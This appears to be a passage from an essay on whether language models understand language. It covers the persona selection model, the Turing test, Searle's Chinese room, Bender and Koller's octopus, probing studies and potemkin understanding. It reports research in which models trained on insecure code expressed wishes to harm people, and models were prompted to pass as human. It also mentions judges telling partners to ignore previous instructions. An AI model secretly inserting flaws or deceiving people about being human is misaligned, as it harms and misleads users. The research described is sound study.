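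The token percentages understate the importance of post-training. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, and the first few words of a reply strongly influence the rest. On its own, the base model might never have written "Thank you for asking!" and could have produced another list of questions instead. A few tokens can also make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the benefit of reinforcement learning on maths problems by changing about 4% of positions.

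Style can affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model that tended to answer directly and sometimes wrongly. With only the stylistic changes transferred from the post-trained version, the model began with phrases like "To find", set out its steps in order, and reached the correct answer more consistently. The steps give the model intermediate results to use in later predictions, so in this case changing the format also changes what the model can do.

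*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) provides stronger evidence against the hypothesis. It compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples of good chatbot answers with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school maths problems or questions that require several steps of reasoning. The models trained on a particular task did far better at it. If the base model had needed only to learn how to talk to users, LIMA's examples should have worked about as well. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that 1,000 maths problems are also very few, and that the base model must already have known most of the maths.

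*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to clarify what the two sides are arguing about. It measures how much information someone must add to a model to get good performance on a task, defined as the length of the shortest program that achieves it. The program can call on the model, so if a very short one is enough, the model already contained most of the information needed. For maths, translation and following instructions, pretrained models could perform strongly, but often only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough, about as much as a long paragraph.

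The pretraining corpus gives a model its language, most of its facts and a general ability to carry on a dialogue. Post-training makes the model use them whenever someone asks a question, without a carefully written prompt. It also changes the model's style and can improve particular skills.

### The assistant as a character

A base model can continue a politician's speech or an argument between two strangers, and must write differently for each speaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many such characters in pretraining, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, going back to at least 2022. On this account, someone chatting with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

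The account explains some odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude has referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver goods in person wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have little reason to train a chatbot to write this, but people often write such things, so the corpus contains many examples.

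It also explains why narrow training can have broad effects. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on examples of insecure computer code later expressed, in unrelated conversations, a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training made the assistant more like a malicious character, because such a character would secretly insert security flaws. The effect disappeared when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, as one would expect if writing the code then showed only obedience.

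Anthropic compared the internal activity of three models as they played different characters, and found that the characters differed most in how much they resembled an assistant. Consultants and analysts were at one end of this scale, and ghosts and hermits were at the other. According to Marks and colleagues, the same scale exists in the base versions of these models, which have not been trained to be assistants.

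The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest. Chatbots also make mistakes that no ordinary person would make. One version of Claude, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model portraying the assistant badly, much as a novelist writing about a chemist can get the chemistry wrong. That is plausible, but almost any behaviour fits the theory if human-like behaviour counts as support and other behaviour is put down to poor execution. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

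Companies also shape the character deliberately. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be warm and to have good character, but also says that human-like behaviour is the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the online textbook The RLHF Book, describes methods such as removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training data. According to the lecture, public research on the subject was still scarce in mid-2026, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a chatbot's personality its developer chose.

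### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The machines' messages were delayed to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games.

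The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two kinds of prompt. In both, they told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some recent news. The longer prompt also described a character, a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, rarely writes more than five words at a time and doesn't pretend to know much. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, with the shorter prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to turn a person's words into replies. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

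| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to play a character, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without the character, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The model's parameters were the same, so the difference came entirely from the prompt. This makes sense if post-training gives a model the manner of a helpful assistant, because few people are so polite and well informed in a casual chat. The researchers had chosen the character after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study, so the 73% is the score of a carefully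 selected combination.

Judges chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. Some may have been careless, but others chose it because they didn't expect a modern AI system to be rude or sarcastic. The judges were comparing each partner with their idea of a chatbot as well as their idea of a person, so a machine that behaved unlike ChatGPT had an advantage.

Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5 can't have won through superficial tricks alone, since in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. Their data suggest that such tricks may have helped more than they acknowledge. Judges most often explained their decisions by how their partners wrote, including typing errors, and a machine can beat a person on style if the person writes stiffly. But the replies also had to make sense, because judges could say whatever they liked and would often have identified a program that couldn't follow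 the conversation, as they did with ELIZA.

The result is therefore good evidence that a language model can pass for a person in a short, casual conversation. It doesn't show that the model could pass for an hour, or fool experts who know its weaknesses. The most successful judges said something strange to see how their partner would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions, but few judges tried this. The test also provides little evidence of whether a model knows a subject well, because judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who cited a partner's ignorance as a reason for thinking it human were usually right.

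## Whether text alone can produce understanding

A program's ability to pass for a person in a five-minute chat does not settle whether it understands what it writes. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no computer could understand a language just by running a program, however well it conversed. People still disagree about his conclusion, partly because "understanding" can mean at least three things.

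Understanding a word such as "hamburger" can involve three things. The first is **reference**, the link between a word and things in the world, in this case a kind of food. The second is an **internal model**, a structure in a mind or machine whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the subject do. Someone who says "hamburger" probably knows that cooks can burn hamburgers and that customers dislike paying for burnt ones, and needs an internal model to combine such facts to answer a new question. The third is **conscious comprehension**, the experience of grasping what the word means.

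Referring to things, having a model of them and being conscious can each occur without the others. Someone who knows only that elms are trees still refers to elms by saying "elm", despite having almost no model of them. A satnav has a detailed model of a country's roads, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program can answer "no", although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that a program like this literally understood the story.

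Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, he is receiving stories and questions and returning answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He thought the same reasoning applied to any program, including ELIZA.

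The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the version that Searle published in 1984, which has three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by shape alone.
2. Human minds have contents, such as thoughts about hamburgers.
3. Operating on symbols by shape is not enough to produce contents.

It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

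Critics of the first premise object that a running program is a physical process with real effects, not pure form. David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle had argued that a program's formal steps can only produce the next step. He considered the hardware's other effects irrelevant because the same program could run on an arrangement of water pipes. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted people as machines, but believed that thinking depends on the brain's biology roughly as photosynthesis depends on chemistry. If thinking is more like addition, which is the same in any material, the water-pipe example does not show that running a program is not enough for thinking.

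Few people deny the second premise, but some ask how we know it is true of anyone else. We judge that other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so it seems unfair not to judge a computer that does equally well in the same way. Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply may be too short. If creatures without understanding could behave exactly like creatures with it, natural selection could not have favoured those that had it.

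The third premise rests on the Chinese room and has drawn the most criticism. According to the systems reply, Searle is like a computer's processor, only one part of a larger system that does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word refers to hamburgers.

That answer assumes that if anything in Searle's head understands Chinese, Searle does. Defenders of the virtual mind reply think that the program might create a second mind. David Cole pointed out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's. This idea resembles Marks and colleagues' account of the chatbot's assistant as a character, although a character in a novel can seem to understand things without having a mind.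 The reply doesn't establish that there is a second mind, but Searle needs to rule one out, and he can't do that by showing that he doesn't understand Chinese himself.

Other critics suspect that the room misleads us because it is so slow. GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, so a person doing one per second without sleep would need about 11,000 years. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the thought experiment to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Tim Maudlin disagreed that speed matters. If we met beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

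Searle's argument is mainly about conscious comprehension, because his evidence is what the man in the room is aware of. In 2010 he restated the conclusion in terms of consciousness, a shift that the original argument doesn't directly support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The argument gives little reason to doubt that the room has an internal model. The room's rules must somehow reflect how restaurants work, or the answers about the burnt hamburger would be wrong.

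Asking a chatbot whether it understands language doesn't settle the question. When someone asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, it answered that it did. Asked about Searle, it replied that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". Both answers are plausible continuations of what people have written about the question, and post-training can favour either.

### The octopus

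Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a later argument specifically about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

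The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus might pass as B by replying "Cool idea", since B has said such things before, but it can't build the catapult or work out what is wrong with it. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller think it would fail to help.

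Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of language (marks, sounds or tokens) and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a language model trains only on form and that nobody could recover the relation from form alone, so a model trained this way can't learn meaning. Their conclusion concerns reference and communicative intent, and it doesn't depend on whether the octopus in their thought experiment is conscious.

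Piantadosi and Hill dispute the definition, as described below. One objection to the second step is that text is not a random sample of marks. People write about bears because bears exist, and a corpus contains explanations, descriptions of where things are, and reports of what happened when someone tried something. Bender and Koller can reply that all this information is still encoded in form, and that only someone who already knows the code can use it.

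Much therefore depends on whether form alone could reveal the code. Relations between words partly match relations between things. For example, text places Paris nearer to Lyon than to Tokyo, and orange between red and yellow. With enough such relations, perhaps only one way of matching words to things would fit. But structure alone never fully determines what it is the structure of. A description that places a bakery between a church and a station could fit many towns. The mathematician Max Newman raised the same problem for Bertrand Russell's theory of physical knowledge in 1928, pointing out that any large enough collection of objects can be arranged to fit a given structure.

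A mathematical result from 2021 supports both sides. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith proved that a learner that can find out whether two expressions are equivalent can reproduce a language's system of meanings if each expression always has the same value, as in arithmetic. If values can change with context, as the value of "I" or "here" does in English, the task can become impossible for any program.

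The prediction about the bear has not held up well. Bender and Koller tried the request for help on GPT-2 and got useless replies, but today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can criticise a design for a catapult. The octopus had only listened to two people chatting, whereas a web corpus contains a great deal about bears, rope and levers. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that a system could learn from much more text, and replied that there would always be new situations. The success of chatbots suggests that text can supply a usable model of many situations. It does not affect the argument about reference, which allows for a system that says all the right things without its words being about anything.

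### Meaning from roles and from causes

In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. Reference can't be all there is to meaning, because "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns, and "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus. Piantadosi and Hill add that language models probably have internal states that relate to one another somewhat as human concepts do. If so, the models capture important aspects of meaning.

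The best-known objection to their first step comes from Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, the word had the same conceptual role on both planets but referred to different liquids, so a word's conceptual role can't determine what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim to explain only part of meaning. Their second step is an empirical claim, and a critic could say the internal states reflect relations between words rather than concepts. Piantadosi and Hill agree that researchers can settle this only by examining how a model's internal states relate to each other, not by describing its design, training data or objective.

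Putnam's example suggests another way for a model's words to refer to things. People can refer to Aristotle without being able to say much about him, because they learned the name from others, who learned it from others, back to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a language model might belong to such a chain, since it trains on text by people who were referring to things. On the usual account, though, a speaker must also intend to use the name for the same person as those they learned it from. A parrot that repeats "Aristotle" presumably refers to nobody, and it is unclear whether a model has the required intention.

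Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because carrying that information was useful. This account doesn't rely on intentions. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped well survived. Training also selects some internal states over others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is clearest for models trained with human feedback, because people reward answers for being true as well as for sounding like the corpus.

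A sceptic could object that raters reward what they believe, or what persuades them, so training selects states that track the raters' opinions. Mollo and Millière could reply that something can have a function and perform it imperfectly, as a weak heart does. Their view fits pretraining less well, since pretraining rewards only next-token prediction. They would need to show that some internal states improve prediction by carrying information about the world.

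### Prediction and compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that learning to predict text can produce understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports that he regards the patterns of language as a "projection of the world onto text". In his view, a network must work out what produced a text to predict it really well. For example, to predict the name of the murderer in a detective story, a system needs some grasp of who had a motive and who was lying.

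The argument assumes that patterns in text depend on facts about the world, that very good prediction requires finding those patterns, and that finding them requires a model of the reality behind the text. The first assumption is compatible with people writing many false things, because lies and mistakes have causes too. Predicting what a murderer will tell the police requires a better model of the situation than predicting only true statements. The second assumption is more vulnerable, because no real model meets the standard of prediction it describes, and a model with a low average loss can still predict poorly on a rare subject.

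Queloz and Beckmann examine the third assumption using the idea of **compression**, storing data in less space. Good prediction makes compression possible, because a token's loss, converted to bits, is roughly the space needed to record it for someone who has the same model. "Paris" takes 3.3 bits at a probability of 0.1 and only 0.3 bits at 0.8. In their notation, a model M compresses data D if

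L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

where L(M) is the length of the model's description, L(D | M) is the length of what remains to be recorded once the model has made its predictions, and L(D) is the length of the original data.

Their main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of observations into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the catalogue by abbreviating common terms, but nobody could use the shorthand to predict where Venus will be next month, because it captures patterns in the notation rather than in how the planets move. Similarly, a language model could compress its corpus by finding patterns in how people write, without modelling what they write about.

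Queloz and Beckmann define understanding a subject as having a mental model that captures its structure and so makes prediction and compression possible. Understanding is deeper if the mental model is more compact, more accurate and more widely applicable. Newton understood planetary motion better than Kepler because his laws also covered moons, comets and falling objects. Similarly, a language model that has learned English grammar has found a far deeper pattern than one that counts pairs of words, even though both patterns are in the text. Queloz and Beckmann therefore don't conclude that language models merely transcribe text.

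Queloz and Beckmann also say that human understanding favours a few simple principles because people have limited memories, need to show others that they know what they are talking about, and have to teach what they know. A network trained only to predict accurately has none of these pressures, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. Searle would object that their definition leaves out consciousness, but it serves a different purpose, since they think people use the concept of understanding to judge whom to trust and learn from. Their definition also suggests tests, such as whether a system can handle hard or hypothetical cases and whether its errors follow a pattern.

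### Othello, taxis and orbits

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for an internal model in a small network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, played on an 8 × 8 board, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires keeping track of the whole board. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, and they gave the network no rules and no picture of a board.

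The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it wasn't recalling games, the team trained another version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, the new version's error rate was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained a **probe**, a small separate network, to predict from Othello-GPT's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. It was wrong for 1.7% of squares at best, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network. They also changed the internal numbers so that the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a disc flipped. Othello-GPT's predicted legal moves then matched the new board with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the numbers alone. The network was evidently using this information about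 the board to choose moves.

In the original experiment, a simpler probe that only adds up weighted numbers was wrong for about a fifth of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this kind of probe was right over 99% of the time if the squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players, so the player whose turn it is is a more convenient reference point than a fixed colour.

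A 2024 follow-up, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, reports that many of the network's neurons work out the board by applying narrow rules, such as changing the colour of certain discs if someone has just played on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are full. A large collection of such rules can get the board right almost every time without containing anything like the general rule in an Othello manual.

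In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and found larger gaps. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. In a model trained on shortest routes, a probe could also identify the current intersection for about 91% of positions, so by the usual standards that model had learned the map.

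The researchers then tested whether the map was coherent. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The model trained on shortest routes treated them alike in only about 10% of tests. The street map the team reconstructed from its answers included streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. The flaws had practical effects. When the researchers gave the model a 1% chance of being forced into an unexpected turn at each step, the share of trips it completed correctly fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

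A model trained on random routes did much better, scoring about 50% on the same test, and it handled detours well. Random routes include many awkward turns that an efficient driver never makes, so they reveal more of the map. An ordinary corpus is more like the shortest routes, since people write mostly about situations that come up often.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns about the forces behind them. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R², the share of variation its predictions account for, was above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newton's law:

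force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got an odd mixture of sines and cosines that was different for each sample of solar systems.

One could reply that the researchers tested the network on forces, when its original training had only required it to predict orbits. Kepler also predicted the planets' motions without knowing Newton's law. This is a fair defence of the network as a predictor of orbits, but it gives less support to Sutskever's view that good enough prediction would lead to an understanding of the underlying reality. The same paper suggests that Othello models may keep only as much information about the board as they need to find the legal moves, and so confuse different boards that allow the same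 moves.

Networks trained on sequences alone therefore develop internal models, which can be accurate, patchy or limited to what prediction requires. All three studies used small networks and artificial tasks, which makes it possible to compare these internal models with the truth. A chatbot learns from far more varied text but also has far more to learn, so its internal models could be better than these for some subjects and worse for others.

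### What probes can establish

Researchers have applied the same method to models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 the names of thousands of places and trained a simple probe to predict their latitude and longitude from the model's internal numbers. The probe reached an R² of about 0.91 on places around the world that it had not seen, but did much worse on places within New York City.

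A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may even learn the task itself rather than extract what the model has learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang demonstrated this in 2019 by assigning arbitrary labels to words. Some probes learned those labels nearly as well as real grammatical categories. Using simple probes reduces this risk, and so does comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

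To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens, as Li and colleagues did with Othello. Even then, they can detect only the features they test for. The Manhattan probe could identify most intersections but did not reveal the incoherent streets between them. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since Othello-GPT seemed to represent the board poorly until researchers tested for "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

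Probes also can't establish reference on their own. Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the true coordinates when they trained their probe, so the link between the model's numbers and the real Earth came partly from them. Their result shows that the model represents places in roughly the arrangement they have on Earth, which supports the claim that it has an internal model. A critic like Newman would say that the arrangement could fit something else just as well. No probe detects consciousness, because nobody knows what to train it to find.

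Behaviour can provide a different kind of evidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many questions about the same case. For example, a model that acts as though a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease should recommend a test if told to do so when the chance is above 33%, but not if told to do so only when it is above 50%. The researchers used 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

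Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's belief about a case from some of its answers and used that estimate to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, while weaker models were much less consistent. This suggests that the better models' answers often draw on a shared assessment of the case, even when the wording changes. But this is evidence of consistency, and a consistent belief can be false. The study also covered only yes-or-no unknowns, so a model could do well on it and still misapply a concept it defines correctly, a failure that some researchers call potemkin understanding.

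### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

Searle thought that people confuse simulating a process with carrying it out. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and in his view simulating understanding doesn't produce real understanding either. But the comparison doesn't work for every process. A calculator that simulates adding 2 and 3 produces the real sum, because the result is all that addition requires.

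Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that at least some reasoning is like addition, in that simulating it amounts to doing it. They describe reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say this ability can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, uses its intermediate results, notices errors and tries again. People also solve problems with methods they have copied and never fully understood. Kempt and Lavie therefore think it is time to give up the "stochastic parrot" metaphor, which Bender and others used in a 2021 paper to describe systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning.

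Kempt and Lavie consider simulated reasoning a limited kind of reasoning, brittle and prone to failures of common sense, and they don't claim that the models understand. They discuss an objection from Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg that human reasoning starts from theories about what causes what, and that a system with only data about past cases can't form such theories. Kempt and Lavie answer that most people reason from experience most of the time, and that few could meet the standard Newton set. Their reply shows that the standard is too high for ordinary reasoning, but leaves the point about causes unanswered. The orbit experiment gives Felin and Holweg some support, since the network could predict the planets' positions without finding the law that governs them.

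Another problem with relying on behaviour is that a model's written working may have little influence on its answer, as in Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' experiments. Kempt and Lavie's argument is therefore strongest for long problems that the model fails without its working, because the written steps must be contributing to the answer in those cases.

### Systems that learn from more than text

The second step of Bender and Koller's argument is that a language model has only form to learn from. This was true of GPT-3. The systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now also process images, and Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn meaning if its training included suitable information from outside language. A network trained on photographs of hamburgers along with the word has a link to hamburgers that doesn't depend entirely on what people have written about them.

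Tools provide another link. A chatbot that runs a piece of code receives the actual result, including an error message if the code fails. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the results of such tests to change the model's parameters, so the model learns from the effects of its own actions, which the octopus could not do. For most tasks, though, the model interacts with software rather than physical objects, and it gets much less information from a reward for passing a test than a person gets from building a catapult and watching it fail.

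How much these additions matter depends on the kind of understanding. They should improve internal models, because photographs and test results contain information that people seldom write down. They also strengthen the case for reference on views that require causal contact with things, although Mollo and Millière argue that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A camera can supply information that the system never uses to represent anything, and human feedback can connect a text-only model to the world indirectly. The additions don't affect Searle's argument about conscious comprehension. He had already considered a robot with a camera, and replied that the man in the room would only receive more symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that some other connection between a camera and a mind might work even if a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind, but he admitted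 that nobody knew what the right kind was.

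## Fluent output and reliable competence

People who use a chatbot usually care more about whether its answers are right than about whether it understands the subject. They can learn little about its accuracy from how well it writes. **Fluency** means producing grammatical, coherent text that suits its setting, whether or not the text is true. **Competence** means being able to do a kind of task across its normal range of cases. In people the two often go together, because someone who can explain a tax rule clearly has usually had to learn it first. Language models, however, acquired them at different speeds.

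### Knowing a language and using it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between two abilities that ordinary conversation requires. **Formal linguistic competence** is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers use it when they recognise that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "a beautiful five days" is fine although "a days" is not. **Functional linguistic competence** is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and working out what other people think and want.

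In people, fluent language and competence at other tasks depend on different parts of the brain. The areas that respond when someone reads or hears sentences don't respond when the same person does arithmetic or follows computer code. Some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess. People with semantic dementia can go on speaking but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, and they struggle even when a task tests such knowledge with pictures instead of words.

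Models trained on text gain formal competence sooner largely because learning grammar lowers the loss far more than learning facts does. Mahowald and colleagues add that people seldom write down what everyone already knows, so text under-represents common sense.

A small model entered in the BabyLM Challenge scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people. BLiMP tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones such as "The truck has ever tipped over". GPT-2 could write that "people are just machines" and that everything about being with them "is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but makes little sense. Later models could use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax improves, the semantics should too.

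Mahowald and colleagues think functional competence may be achievable, since so much human knowledge exists in writing that a system trained only on text could in principle acquire much of it. They suspect that a system able to use language as people do would need separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, as the brain has. Reasoning models are some evidence against this, since they became much better at mathematics by writing out their working in ordinary words, without a separate reasoning component. But Mahowald and colleagues allow that the separation might develop inside a single network during training, which makes their suggestion hard to refute.

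### Correct definitions, wrong applications

An examiner who asks a student to define a haiku doesn't normally check a thousand of the student's poems as well. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this shortcut works for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write every haiku wrongly in the same way.

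They call a set of questions a **keystone** if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept, and if no question in the set is superfluous. In their notation, f(x) is someone's verdict on whether x is a correct use of the concept, and f* is the right verdict. A set S is a keystone if, for every way f in which a person might interpret the concept,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

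The guarantee covers only human interpretations. A language model might misunderstand what a haiku is in a way no person would, so it could answer every question in S correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this **potemkin understanding**, after the sham villages of Russian legend. If potemkin understanding is common, a model's score on an exam designed for people is weak evidence of what else the model can do.

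The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
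| Generating | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | About 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku with a part missing | 0.40 | About 40% |

The classification rate of 0.55 is on a different scale from the 0.40 for the other two tasks. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for pure guessing. Without the doubling, the rate is about 0.28, so the models did better at classifying than at the other two tasks. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

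Some students can recite a definition but not apply it, which suggests that a definition alone is too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by also requiring correct answers to some classification questions, and found only modest improvement. However, their standard for success was strict, because a model had to answer all 10 further questions correctly. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time would meet that standard for only about 35% of concepts (0.9^10).

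The tasks may also be hard for people. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. People could disagree about some of the material, such as posts from a Reddit forum for asking "am I overreacting?", which behavioural scientists labelled for signs of bias. The experiment clearly shows that these models applied concepts less well than they defined them, but it gives weaker support to the claim that no human would show the same pattern.

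The team also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades were inconsistent with the models' own answers in about 31% of cases, a rate the team again doubles, to 0.62. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did no better than average on this test (0.66). But when it produced an example of a concept and later had to classify that example, its inconsistency rate was only 0.03, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. The newest models in the study date from January 2025, so these rates don't describe the chatbots of late 2026.

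### Probable answers come more easily

In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tried to predict where language models would fail from what the models had been trained to do. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word (the "autoregression" of the title) should be better at producing probable text than improbable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

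GPT-4 did better on two text tasks when the correct answer was a probable sentence. The first was decoding the rot-13 cipher, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who knows the rule can decode nonsense as easily as sense, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The second task was reversing the order of the words in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

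McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

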